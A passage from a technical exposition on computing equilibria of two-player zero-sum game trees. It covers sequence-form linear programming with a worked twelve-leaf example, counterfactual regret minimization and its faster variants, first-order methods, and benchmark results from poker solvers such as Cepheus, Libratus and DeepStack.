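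For any strategy of player 2, the smallest possible u₀ is the most that player 1 can get against it. He wants to make that amount as small as he can. Both minimizations go in the same direction, so they merge into one program. It minimizes u₀ subject to the seven constraints and to

y(p) + y(q) = 1, y(s) + y(t) = 1, and no negative weights.

Any solution gives player 2 a max-min strategy.

For a general game, let Ex = e stand for player 1's equations and Fy = f for player 2's. Von Stengel derives the program in the same three steps and writes it as

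minimize eᵀu subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay, Fy = f and y ≥ 0.

Here eᵀu is just u₀, because the vector e has a 1 in its first place and zeros elsewhere. The dual of this program is

maximize fᵀv subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

Its solution x is a max-min strategy for player 1. Farina derives this second program directly from player 2's best reply to a fixed x. Both programs have feasible solutions, so their optimal values are equal. This equality proves the minimax theorem for game trees with perfect recall without using the payoff matrix. An algorithm that solves either program together with its dual therefore finds an equilibrium.

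Ponssard (1974) gave an early program of this general kind in *A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games*. The paper formulates zero-sum games with incomplete information as linear programs whose primal and dual variables represent the two players' behavior strategies.

### Solving the twelve-leaf game

Player 2's program is small enough to solve by hand, because his two choices affect different constraints. If we replace y(q) with 1 − y(p), the constraints for RU and RV become

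u(UV) ≥ 4 − 2y(p) and u(UV) ≥ 4y(p) − 1.

The first bound falls as y(p) grows and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet. That happens at y(p) = 5/6, where both equal 7/3. In the same way, the constraints for C and D become

u(CD) ≥ 14 − 6y(s) and u(CD) ≥ 11 + 3y(s),

which meet at y(s) = 1/3, where both equal 12. Then u(LR) is the larger of 1 and 7/3, and the value of the game is

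u₀ = 1 + 7/3 + 12 = 46/3, or about 15.33.

Player 1's program has an unknown v₀ for player 2's empty sequence and one for each of his information sets. She maximizes v₀ subject to her own equations and these five constraints:

- v₀ ≤ x(∅) + x(L) + 4x(C) + 8x(D) + v(pq) + v(st)
- v(pq) ≤ 2x(RU) + 3x(RV)
- v(pq) ≤ 4x(RU) − x(RV)
- v(st) ≤ 4x(C) + 6x(D)
- v(st) ≤ 10x(C) + 3x(D)

The solution is x(R) = 1, x(RU) = 2/3, x(RV) = 1/3, x(C) = 1/3 and x(D) = 2/3. The constraints then allow v(pq) = 7/3, v(st) = 16/3 and v₀ = 46/3. So player 1 always chooses R after a, and then chooses U with probability 2/3. After b or c, she chooses C with probability 1/3. Player 2 chooses p with probability 5/6 and s with probability 1/3.

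We can check this against the 8 × 4 payoff matrix without knowing how anyone found it. Player 1's strategy mixes the four rows that begin with R: R, U, C with probability 2/9, R, U, D with 4/9, R, V, C with 1/9, and R, V, D with 2/9. In the column for p, s, her average is

(2 × 11 + 4 × 17 + 1 × 12 + 2 × 18)/9 = 138/9 = 46/3,

and the other three columns give the same number. Player 2 therefore can't reduce her payoff by changing his plan. Against his strategy, each of the four rows that begin with R earns 46/3 and each of the four that begin with L earns 14, so she can't gain by changing hers.

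Linear programming methods usually produce such a certificate automatically because, as von Stengel notes, they compute a dual solution alongside the primal one. The dual solution proves that the primal one is optimal.

### What the dual unknowns measure

At the optimum, player 1 averages 20 when she chooses between C and D. Chance picks b or c only 3/5 of the time, so u(CD) is 3/5 × 20 = 12. Similarly, she averages 35/3 when she chooses between U and V, but chance picks a only 1/5 of the time, so u(UV) is 1/5 × 35/3 = 7/3.

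In general, the unknown for an information set is the expected payoff that the player can obtain from there onward, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to reach it. Player 1's own probability of getting there is not included. If she always chose L, she would never choose between U and V, but u(UV) would still be 7/3 against the same opponent. The constraint for R uses this value because it compares what she could earn by going to that information set with what she earns by choosing L. Regret minimization, a method for much larger trees, uses the same kind of weighted payoff.

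Multiplying by these probabilities in advance also lets the program add payoffs from different branches. Player 1's total is 1 for the leaf after d, plus 7/3 for the branch after a, plus 12 for the branches after b and c.

### Why every choice in use does equally well

The proof that u₀ is an upper bound also shows exactly how far any strategy falls short of it. Call the difference between the two sides of a constraint its slack. Multiplying the constraints by the weights and adding them gives

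u₀ − player 1's expected payoff = the sum of x(σ) × slack(σ) over all her sequences σ.

No term in the sum is negative. If she is playing a best reply and u solves the dual, the left side is zero, so every term is zero. Any sequence with positive weight therefore has no slack. This condition is called complementary slackness, and von Stengel identifies it with the rule that only best replies can have positive probability.

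In the example, only L has slack. It earns her 1, while R earns 7/3, so choosing L a tenth of the time would lower her expected payoff by 0.1 × 4/3, or about 0.13. She uses both U and V, which each earn 7/3, and both C and D, which each earn 12.

So at each information set that a player's own choices can reach, every choice the player uses with positive probability does equally well. This is the indifference condition. Each player's probabilities still matter because they leave the other player with nothing to gain by switching. If player 1 always chose R, U and C, she would still average 46/3 against an opponent who keeps to the optimal mixture, but he could then switch to p and s and cut her payoff to 11.

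Kuhn poker works this way too. If player 1 bets with every King and with a third of her Jacks, player 2 loses a dollar on average with the Queen whether he calls her bet or folds. If he calls a third of the time, a Jack also costs her a dollar on average whether she bets or passes. To see this, suppose she bets with the Jack and he calls with probability c when he has the Queen. He always calls with the King. Her average is then

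½(−2) + ½[−2c + (1 − c)] = −1/2 − 3c/2,

and this equals −1 at c = 1/3.

### The payoff matrix as a special case

In a game given as a payoff matrix, player 1's only equation is that her probabilities add up to 1, so the dual of her best-reply program has a single unknown u. If aᵢⱼ is the payoff when she plays row i and he plays column j, player 2's program is

minimize u subject to u ≥ Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ for every row i, Σⱼ yⱼ = 1 and y ≥ 0.

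This is the classical program for a matrix game. The program for a tree contains smaller programs of the same form. For example, the constraints for RU and RV are the classical program for the matrix

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2 | 4 |
| **V** | 3 | −1 |

and the constraint for R passes its value up to the choice between L and R.

For a matrix game, von Stengel also gives a simpler version without u. Adding a constant to every payoff raises the value by that constant and leaves the optimal strategies unchanged, so we can assume every payoff is positive. We then divide player 2's probabilities by u. They now add up to 1/u, so minimizing u means maximizing their sum.

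Adding 2 to every payoff in the small matrix gives the program

maximize a + b subject to 4a + 6b ≤ 1, 5a + b ≤ 1, and a, b ≥ 0.

Its solution is a = 5/26 and b = 1/26. Their sum is 6/26, so u is the reciprocal, 13/3. Subtracting the 2 gives 7/3, as before. Multiplying a and b by u gives the probabilities 5/6 and 1/6.

John von Neumann and George Dantzig noticed the connection between matrix games and linear programming in the late 1940s, when linear programming was taking shape. One can also turn a linear program into a zero-sum game, although the operations researcher Adler describes this as somewhat more involved than turning a game into a linear program.

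### The size of the program

The central theorem, due to Romanovsky and von Stengel, is that the equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game with perfect recall are the solutions of this linear program and its dual, and that the program's size is linear in the size of the game tree.

Player 2's program has one unknown for each of his sequences, one for each of player 1's information sets, and u₀. It has one inequality for each of player 1's sequences, one equation for each of player 2's information sets, and one equation for his empty sequence. Each of these counts is at most the number of positions in the tree, including the leaves.

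Most of the coefficients are zero. The matrix A has at most one nonzero entry for each leaf. In the matrix E, each sequence has a 1 in the equation that introduces it and a −1 for each information set that comes directly after it. The number of nonzero entries in E is therefore the number of player 1's sequences plus the number of player 1's information sets. The same holds for F and player 2. In the twelve-leaf game, A, E and F have 12 + 10 + 7 = 29 nonzero entries.

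For Kuhn poker, Farina leaves out the empty sequence and writes player 1's program with 12 weights and 6 dual unknowns, subject to 6 equations and 12 inequalities. The constraints on the weights can be built entirely from a table that lists, for each of player 1's information sets, the available choices and the last choice she made before reaching it.

The savings are much greater for the 1,023-position tree that von Stengel and colleagues used in their timing tests. Player 2's program has 343 unknowns, 343 inequalities and 86 equations. The classical program for the reduced payoff matrix would have 32,769 unknowns and 65,536 inequalities.

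### Why the running time is polynomial

A small linear program doesn't guarantee a polynomial running time, because its numbers could be very long. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the known bound for the ellipsoid method is polynomial in the number of unknowns, the number of constraints and the number L of bits needed to write down the data. Longer numbers slow down each arithmetic operation and also increase the number of operations.

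We assume that the game's payoffs and chance probabilities are whole numbers or fractions. Each leaf's entry in the sequence matrix is its payoff multiplied by all the chance probabilities on its path. The numerator and denominator of this product can be long, but not exponentially long, because a product of whole numbers has at most as many digits as its factors have together. For instance, if a path has 100 chance moves, each with a three-digit denominator, the denominator of the path's probability has at most 300 digits. The denominator may be very large, but it affects the running time only through its number of digits.

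When several leaves contribute to the same entry, we add their fractions. The product of all the denominators in the tree is a common denominator, and it has no more digits than those denominators have in total. L is therefore polynomial in the length of the game's description, and so is the running time.

The output is also of manageable length. The feasible solutions to a linear program form a region with flat faces. If the region has corners and the program has an optimum, some corner is optimal. The game programs satisfy both conditions. At a corner, enough constraints hold with equality to determine every unknown, so the corner is the solution to a system of linear equations. If the coefficients are rational, the solution is too, so players with perfect recall never need irrational probabilities like the 2 − √2 of the forgetful player in the altered bit game.

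By Cramer's rule, each unknown is a ratio of two determinants, which bounds the length of these fractions. Player 2's optimal y(p), for example, solves 4 − 2y(p) = 4y(p) − 1, or 6y(p) = 5, so its denominator is 6. For k equations in k unknowns, a determinant is a sum of k! products, each with k factors. If the coefficients are whole numbers with at most d digits, the determinant has at most about k(d + log₁₀ k) digits. Turning weights into the probabilities of a behavior strategy takes one more division at each information set, so those probabilities also have polynomial length.

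Checking every corner is infeasible for a large game. *Advances in Convex Optimization* points out that the number of linear systems to solve grows exponentially with the size of the program. Dantzig's simplex method examines the corners in a clever order and usually finishes quickly, but in the worst case it takes exponentially many steps.

In its traditional form, the simplex method for linear programming moves from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a path of polynomial length always connects any two corners. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI disproved the conjecture on November 24, 2026, so no rule for choosing edges can make the traditional method run in polynomial time on every linear program.

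This has little practical effect. The smallest counterexample has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to Huiberts, and working implementations don't keep strictly to the corners. One trick is to shift the bounds slightly, and Huiberts and co-authors had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time. The counterexamples are also general polytopes, so they don't show that the traditional method is slow on the linear programs that come from game trees.

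The second result, which OpenAI released on the same day, is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic operations it needs is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of unknowns and constraints, however many digits the data have. Applied to the sequence form, it solves a game in a number of operations polynomial in the size of the tree alone, though payoffs with many digits still make each operation slower.

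### Koller and Megiddo's algorithm of 1992

Koller and Megiddo's earlier program, which described only player 1 by realization weights, maximized her guarantee v subject to her equations and one constraint for each of player 2's pure strategies. In the twelve-leaf game, the constraint for q and s is

v ≤ x(∅) + x(L) + 4x(RU) − x(RV) + 8x(C) + 14x(D).

There are only four such constraints here, but there would be 1,048,576 if player 2 had 20 information sets on different branches, with two choices at each.

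The ellipsoid method doesn't need the whole list of constraints. It starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain a solution if one exists, and tests its center. If the center violates a constraint, all solutions lie on one side of a flat cut through the center, so the method encloses that half in a smaller ellipsoid and tests the new center. It stops when the center satisfies every constraint or the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. If the solutions form a set with no volume, the method can first loosen the constraints very slightly. The number of cuts depends on the number of unknowns and the length of the coefficients, but not on the number of constraints.

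Finding a violated constraint, or establishing that none exists, is the separation problem. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Problems with exponentially many constraints* gives a simple example in which the unknowns x₁ to xₙ must satisfy

Σ aᵢxᵢ ≥ |S|, summing over the indices i in S,

for every set S of indices from 1 to n, where |S| is the number of indices in S. That makes 2ⁿ constraints. To find a violated one, however, we can put into S every index for which aᵢxᵢ is less than 1. If there are no such indices, every constraint holds.

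Backward induction solves the separation problem for a game. Given weights for player 1 and a proposed guarantee v, it finds player 2's best reply. If that reply gives player 1 less than v, its constraint is violated. Otherwise, every pure strategy of player 2 gives player 1 at least v, so all the constraints hold.

Suppose the center of the ellipsoid has player 1 tossing a fair coin at each information set, with v = 14. Then x(L), x(C) and x(D) are 1/2, while x(RU) and x(RV) are 1/4. The algorithm adds up what each of player 2's choices would pay her:

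- p gives 2/4 + 3/4 = 1.25, and q gives 4/4 − 1/4 = 0.75, so he chooses q.
- s gives 4/2 + 6/2 = 5, and t gives 10/2 + 3/2 = 6.5, so he chooses s.

The leaves where he makes no choice add 1 + 1/2 + 4/2 + 8/2 = 7.5, so she gets 13.25 in total. This is less than 14, so the algorithm uses the constraint for q and s to make its cut and never checks the other three constraints.

In the same calculation, player 2 can choose between p and q without considering s and t, so the program doesn't need a separate constraint for each combination of choices. The sequence-form program has one unknown for each of his information sets, v(pq) and v(st), and requires each unknown to be no larger than the payoff from either choice at that set. With 20 information sets on different branches, this replaces the 1,048,576 constraints with 41 constraints and 20 extra unknowns.

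### Games that are not zero-sum

This approach fails when the players' payoffs don't add up to zero. Suppose player 2 has his own payoff matrix B. Both players' equilibrium strategies are still best replies and still satisfy complementary slackness, but maximizing player 2's payoff may no longer mean minimizing u₀, so the two minimizations don't merge. We instead have to solve a linear complementarity problem, which means finding strategies and dual unknowns for both players that satisfy all the linear constraints, with no slack for any sequence that has positive weight. Weight times slack, added up over both players' sequences, is u₀ + w₀ − xᵀ(A + B)y, where w₀ is the dual bound on player 2's payoff. In a zero-sum game A + B is zero, which leaves a linear expression to minimize, but in other games the products of weights remain. Hou and colleagues recount that Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel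 found equilibria of such games by applying Lemke's algorithm, a method for linear complementarity problems, to the sequence form. The problem is still about as large as the tree, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even for a game given as a payoff matrix.

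## Solving very large game trees

The sequence-form program grows only in proportion to the game tree, but real card games have enormous trees. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, according to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019). The no-limit version has more than 10¹⁶⁰. Storing one eight-byte number for each decision point of the limit game would take about 2,500 terabytes.

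Linear programming solvers run out of memory on much smaller trees than methods that only multiply the payoff matrix A by a list of weights. *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) traces this to the size of A, which can have a nonzero entry for every leaf. One no-limit hold'em endgame in the paper's tests has 95,220 sequences but 58.7 million nonzero entries. A solver needs the whole matrix written out. The other methods can compute the entries as they go, because in most real games the rules determine each entry from the two players' sequences.

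Each step of a solver also takes a lot of computation. The barrier method, which moves through the inside of the feasible region instead of along its edges, needs few steps but solves a large system of linear equations at each one. When Zhang and Sandholm ran it on the original matrices of nine hold'em endgames, it ran out of memory or exceeded the one-hour limit every time.

Researchers still solved some substantial poker games this way. In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer's Gala system, which built the sequence-form program from a description of a game's rules, solved poker games with about 140,000 positions. In the mid-2000s Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm solved Rhode Island Hold'em, a simplified poker game with 3.1 billion positions. The game's sequence-form program would have had about 91 million rows, but they cut this to about 1.2 million by merging strategically equivalent hands.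 The solver still ran for more than a week.

### Measuring an approximate solution

Most methods for larger trees stop at an approximate solution, so we need to measure how good it is. The exploitability of a strategy is the amount that a best-responding opponent gains over the value of the game, which is 0 for an optimal strategy. The twelve-leaf game is worth 46/3 to player 1, but always choosing R, U and C guarantees her only 11, so that strategy has exploitability 13/3.

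For a pair of strategies, we can compute the sum of the two exploitabilities, called the Nash gap, without knowing the value of the game. It equals player 1's best-reply payoff against player 2's strategy, minus the payoff she gets when he makes his best reply to hers. Many papers, including *StratFormer* (2026), report half of the Nash gap as the exploitability. In poker the usual unit is the milli-big-blind per hand, where a milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the larger of the two forced bets.

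### Regret at one information set

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and co-authors introduced in 2007, finds approximate solutions by playing a game against itself many times. After each round, it adjusts the probabilities at every information set separately.

The regret for a choice at an information set is how much better it would have done than the player's current mixture there. CFR computes this difference from the weighted payoffs that appeared as dual unknowns in the linear program. The weights leave out the player's own probability of reaching the set, which amounts to assuming that she tries to get there. The name "counterfactual" refers to this assumption.

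One round has four steps, which Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, set out as follows:

1. Work down the tree, computing the probability of reaching each position.
2. Work back up, computing the value of each choice.
3. Add each choice's regret in this round to its running total.
4. Set the probabilities for the next round by regret matching.

Regret matching makes each choice with a probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If R(c) is the total for choice c, its next probability is

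max(R(c), 0) / Σ max(R(d), 0),

where the sum runs over all the choices d at the information set. If no total is positive, all choices become equally likely.

In the twelve-leaf game, suppose both players begin by choosing each action with probability 1/2 at every decision point. U is worth 3 to player 1 and V is worth 1, so her mixture is worth 2. Her regret is 1 for U and −1 for V, so in round 2 she always chooses U. The same calculation leads her to choose R and D. Player 2 loses an average of 1.25 with p and 0.75 with q. His regret is −0.25 for p and 0.25 for q, so he switches to q.

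In round 2 he loses 4 by playing q against R and U, whereas he would have lost only 2 with p. His total regret for p rises by 2 to 1.75, while the total for q stays at 0.25. In round 3 he therefore chooses p with probability 1.75/2 = 7/8.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of U | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total regret for U afterwards | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total regret for V afterwards | −1 | −6 | −5.75 |
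| Probability of p | 1/2 | 0 | 7/8 |
| Total regret for p afterwards | −0.25 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Total regret for q afterwards | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.5 |

### Why local regrets are enough

A player's overall regret is the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponent in the same rounds and what she earned. Player 1 earned 14.25, 19 and 15 in the three rounds, a total of 48.25. Choosing R, U and D every time would have earned 50.5, so her overall regret is 2.25. Her total regrets for R, U and D are 0.5, 1 and 0.75, which also add up to 2.25.

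The two figures agree because of the addition that gave the slack formula for the dual program. Put the values of her current strategy in place of the dual unknowns. The slack of each sequence is then its regret with the sign reversed, and adding up the constraints gives, for any other strategy x*,

payoff of x* − payoff of the current strategy = the sum of x*(σ) × regret(σ) over all her sequences σ.

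Summed over all the rounds, her overall regret is at most the sum, over her information sets, of the largest positive total regret at each, because the weights of x* on the choices at each information set add up to at most 1. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) gives a version that weights each local regret by the probability that x* plays to reach that information set.

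This argument needs perfect recall, because it relies on a single sequence leading to each information set. In the bit game, player 1 forgets her first bit. If everyone chooses by tossing a fair coin, she has no local regret at any information set, yet picking 0 both times would raise her average payoff from 1/4 to 1/2.

Regret matching also keeps the local regrets small. In each round, the regrets at an information set average zero when we weight them by the current probabilities. Those probabilities are proportional to the positive totals, so

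Σ max(R(c), 0) × (new regret for c) = 0.

When we square the updated positive totals and add them up, the cross terms cancel, so the sum of squares grows by at most the sum of the squared new regrets. With N choices and regrets of at most L per round, the sum of squares is at most NL²T after T rounds. No total can then exceed L√(NT), so the average regret per round falls at least as fast as 1/√T. *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* (Waugh and Bagnell, 2014) credits the L√(NT) bound to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell.

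### Why the average strategies become optimal

The average strategies over all rounds approach an optimal pair, but the strategies in individual rounds need not converge. For example, Player 1 has chosen R, U and D two rounds in a row, although that plan is far from optimal.

Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average realization weights. Payoffs are linear in these weights, so any fixed strategy of player 1 earns exactly T times as much against the sequence of player 2's strategies as it earns once against ȳ. Therefore

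player 1's regret = T × (her best-reply payoff against ȳ) − what she earned,

player 2's regret = what she earned − T × (what x̄ guarantees her).

When we add these equations, the amount she earned cancels, so the Nash gap of the average strategies is the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T. In the example, the regrets are 2.25 and 5, so the gap is 7.25/3, or about 2.42. Calculated directly, the exploitability is about 0.92 for her average strategy and 1.5 for his, which also add up to about 2.42.

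Each player's average strategy must be computed from averaged realization weights. Player 1's average weights are 5/6 for R and 3/4 for RU, so her average strategy chooses U with probability (3/4)/(5/6) = 0.9. Averaging the probabilities of U directly would give 0.83, because it would give round 1 full weight even though she chose R only half the time in that round.

In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach an exploitability of ε is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the exploitability takes four times as many rounds. Actual runs usually need far fewer rounds than this.

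### Faster versions of CFR

In round 3, player 2 mostly chose p, so V was worth 2.5 and U only 2.25. Player 1 should start choosing V some of the time, but V's total regret is −5.75, and it would take many good rounds to make that total positive. CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, resets every negative total to zero after each round. With that change alone, V's total regret is 1/3 after round 3, and player 1 chooses V a quarter of the time in round 4.

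Discounted CFR (DCFR) shrinks old regrets. The standard version halves negative totals every round and multiplies positive ones by t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1) after round t (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*). Predictive CFR+ (PCFR+) predicts the next round's regrets, usually from the previous round, and chooses probabilities as if it had already added them to the totals. These versions also give later rounds more weight in the average strategy.

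Another improvement is to update the players alternately, so that player 2 responds to the strategy player 1 has just adopted. Li and Huang (2026) report in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* that this routinely makes the method 10 to 100 times faster, for reasons that remain largely unexplained. They tested the common idea that alternation works like perfectly predicting the opponent's next move, and found that the standard predictive methods behave differently.

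Alternation also invalidates the proof above, because the two players' regrets are now computed from different pairs of strategies and the amounts earned no longer cancel. The original correctness proof for CFR+ did not account for this. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) corrects the proof by showing that each update improves the player's strategy.

If even one pass over the tree takes too long, Monte Carlo CFR samples part of the tree and uses estimates that equal the true regrets on average. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) refines this method by changing only how the algorithm draws the chance moves.

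### First-order methods

A first-order method works directly on the polytope of realization weights. Player 2 wants to minimize player 1's best-reply payoff. In the twelve-leaf game, the part of this payoff that depends on player 2's choice between p and q is the larger of 4 − 2y(p) and 4y(p) − 1. The two lines meet in a corner at the optimum, y(p) = 5/6, where the slope jumps from −2 to 4. A method that just follows the slope downhill tends to overshoot the corner and then reverse direction.

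Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique, published in 2005, rounds off such corners by replacing each best reply with a mixture that favors better choices, then gradually reducing the smoothing. One such mixture makes each choice with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If U is worth 3 and V is worth 1, player 1 chooses U with probability e³/(e³ + e), or about 0.88. Waugh and Bagnell show that computing this smoothed reply takes a single pass through the information sets, just like computing an ordinary best reply.

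First-order methods take a number of steps proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so they should eventually overtake CFR. But Zhang and colleagues report that in practice they have lagged behind regret matching on larger games. Waugh and Bagnell prove that regret matching is itself a first-order method with a particular choice of step size.

Zhang and colleagues use this connection to combine the advantages of both. The error of PCFR+ can shrink as slowly as 1/√T even on a game with a 3 × 3 payoff matrix, because the total regrets that control its step size can shrink and make its strategies unstable. Their version prevents this and achieves an error proportional to 1/T. For game trees, the proof requires an equilibrium in which each player's strategy gives positive weight to reaching each of their own information sets. The constants also depend on the game, so the better rate doesn't guarantee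 a faster solution at a given accuracy. In their experiments, no algorithm was best on every game.

First-order steps can also solve the linear program itself. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, a general-purpose first-order solver that runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and *D-PDLP* (2026) spreads the work over several GPUs. PDLP avoids solving the large systems of equations that slow down the barrier method, but it still needs the constraint matrix.

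### Making the linear program sparser

Zhang and Sandholm compress the payoff matrix so that ordinary solvers can process it. Suppose each player holds one of 1,024 hands, ranked by strength, and player 1 wins a dollar if her hand is stronger. The matrix has 523,776 nonzero entries. About half of them, 262,144, form a block in which player 1 has one of the strongest 512 hands and player 2 one of the weakest 512.

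Every entry in that block is 1, so only the total weight of player 1's strong hands matters. We can introduce a new unknown for this total. Defining it takes 512 coefficients, and using it in 512 constraints takes another 512, so 1,024 coefficients replace the block's 262,144. Repeating this within the strong hands and within the weak hands reduces the whole matrix to about 10,240 coefficients.

In general, their algorithm searches for sparse matrices Â, U and V with A = Â + UVᵀ and adds a new unknown for each column of U. Finding even the best single column is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a good column that may not be the best. It reduced the endgame with 58.7 million entries to 740,218 entries. The table gives the results for that endgame on one processor core. The factored time includes 145 seconds for compression.

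| Method | Time | Memory | Nash gap in big blinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, original matrix | 2,904 s | 5,569 MB | 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Simplex, factored matrix | 509 s | 259 MB | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| DCFR written for poker | 509 s | 572 MB | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The DCFR program in this test was suited to endgames that start one betting round earlier, and Zhang and Sandholm estimate that it therefore needed about 20 times as much time and memory as it otherwise would have. On an endgame that starts at that earlier round, DCFR reached a gap of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ using 133 MB of memory. In the same total time, the barrier method on the factored matrix reached a gap of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ using 1,545 MB.

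### How the three families compare

| | CFR | First-order methods | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per step | One pass over the tree | About one pass over the tree | Updating or solving a large system of equations |
| Steps for accuracy ε | At most proportional to 1/ε², usually far fewer | Proportional to 1/ε | Proportional to log(1/ε) for the barrier method |
| Memory | A few numbers per sequence if the rules give the payoffs | Similar to CFR | All nonzero entries, plus working space |
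| Accuracy in practice | Good quickly, slow to become very high | Usually behind CFR on large trees | Close to the limits of computer arithmetic |

Linear programming is faster than CFR when the game tree's matrix fits in memory and high accuracy matters. Zhang and Sandholm compared linear programming solvers with general-purpose CFR programs on thirteen games, using one core. In every game, at least one linear programming solver reached the target accuracy first. On a version of Leduc poker with thirteen card ranks, the barrier method took 0.24 seconds and CFR took about half an hour. On a battleship game with 3.2 million sequences, the barrier method took 17 seconds, and they estimated that CFR would need about a day.

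These tests predate the fast GPU versions of CFR. Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as matrix operations and ran it on a GPU. On a Battleship game tree with 52 million positions, their version was about 4,100 times faster than the C++ program in OpenSpiel, a standard software library for games. On Kuhn poker it was 360 times slower, because starting each operation on the GPU took longer than the arithmetic.

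However, OpenSpiel is a weak baseline. Li and Huang (2026) point out in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that good single-threaded CPU code for poker was still much faster than Kim and Sandholm's program. *GPU-CFR* then removed most of the overhead by working out the whole sequence of operations in advance. On eight games, it ran 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's code on the same hardware. A round on a hold'em subgame with 433,610 positions took 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 102 milliseconds for LiteEFG, a fast CPU program. On Kuhn poker, however, LiteEFG was about 14 times faster.

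The largest game in that paper is an endgame from a poker match, with 36 million positions. Kim and Sandholm's program completed 1,000 rounds in 11.8 seconds, while Li and Huang's took 13.9. Both programs reached an exploitability of about 10 chips in a game worth about 544. LiteEFG took 46 minutes to complete 200 rounds.

*GPU-CFR* also compares the update rules on twelve games, running each for 1,000 rounds. With alternating updates, PCFR+ was the most accurate on six games and DCFR on the other six, including both hold'em subgames. On the larger subgame, the exploitability was 0.0525 with plain CFR, 0.00093 with CFR+ and 0.00027 with DCFR. Alternating updates gave better results than simultaneous ones in 44 of 48 comparisons, and in 41 after allowing for their extra computation.

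As of late 2026, linear programming is the better choice for small and medium trees when the answer must be nearly exact, and for larger trees whose matrices compress well. DCFR or PCFR+ on a GPU is the best choice for a moderately accurate answer on a tree with millions of positions. The boundary between the two is uncertain because the tests of compressed linear programs used a single core, while those of the new CFR programs used much more powerful hardware.

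### The landmark poker results

CFR+ produced the first essentially complete solution of a poker game that people play competitively. In 2015 Michael Bowling and co-authors announced that their program Cepheus had solved heads-up limit hold'em. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives its exploitability as 0.986 milli-big-blinds per game, so a perfect opponent would win only about one big blind per thousand hands on average. Cepheus divided the tree after the second betting round and gave each computer its own subtrees, as Kim and Sandholm describe.

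No-limit hold'em is far too large to solve in full. In 2017 two programs, Libratus and DeepStack, beat professionals at the two-player game. Libratus used Monte Carlo CFR, typically on 196 computers, to compute a strategy for a simplified game, then calculated more detailed strategies during play. DeepStack looked only a limited distance ahead and used neural networks to estimate the values of positions beyond that point. ReBeL later unified the two approaches, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

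Computing strategies during play now takes much less hardware. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li and Huang run CFR on a limited-depth hold'em tree of more than a billion positions, using a desktop device. Each iteration takes about 50 milliseconds, so five seconds allows roughly 100 iterations.

### What remains guaranteed after simplification

These programs solve a simplified game tree for no-limit hold'em, so an accurate solution may still be a poor strategy for the full game. How much of the guarantee applies to the full game depends on the kind of simplification.

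Lossless abstraction merges only situations that are strategically equivalent, such as hands that differ only by swapping suits, so an optimal strategy for the smaller tree is also optimal for the original. Removing dominated actions is also safe. An action is dominated if some mixture of the other actions at the same information set never does worse, whatever the opponent does, and sometimes does better. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) proves that every equilibrium of the reduced game extends to an equilibrium of the original game, provided both players have perfect recall.

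Lossy abstraction merges hands that are merely similar, or allows only a few bet sizes. The value and exploitability computed in the smaller game are then unreliable estimates of those in the original, and the errors can be large. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) found that programs with merged hands lost more than three big blinds per hand to their worst-case opponents, while a player who folds every hand loses three quarters of a big blind on average. The programs tested included the second- and third-best entrants in that year's computer poker competition, so strong results against ordinary opponents are no evidence of low exploitability.

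If an abstraction makes players forget information they had earlier in the game, as some poker abstractions do, the convergence proof for CFR no longer applies, even within the smaller, abstracted game.

One remedy is to solve the later part of the game again, in more detail, once play gets there. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) tests such methods by computing exploitability without merging hands. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) reduces the computation by stopping at a limited depth and letting the opponent choose among several ways to continue from there. In its tests on a smaller version of no-limit hold'em, this lost little accuracy.

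With a neural network at the depth limit, the guarantee depends on the network's error. *DeepStack* (2017) proves that after d re-solving steps, with at least T rounds of a CFR variant in each, the exploitability is at most

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε,

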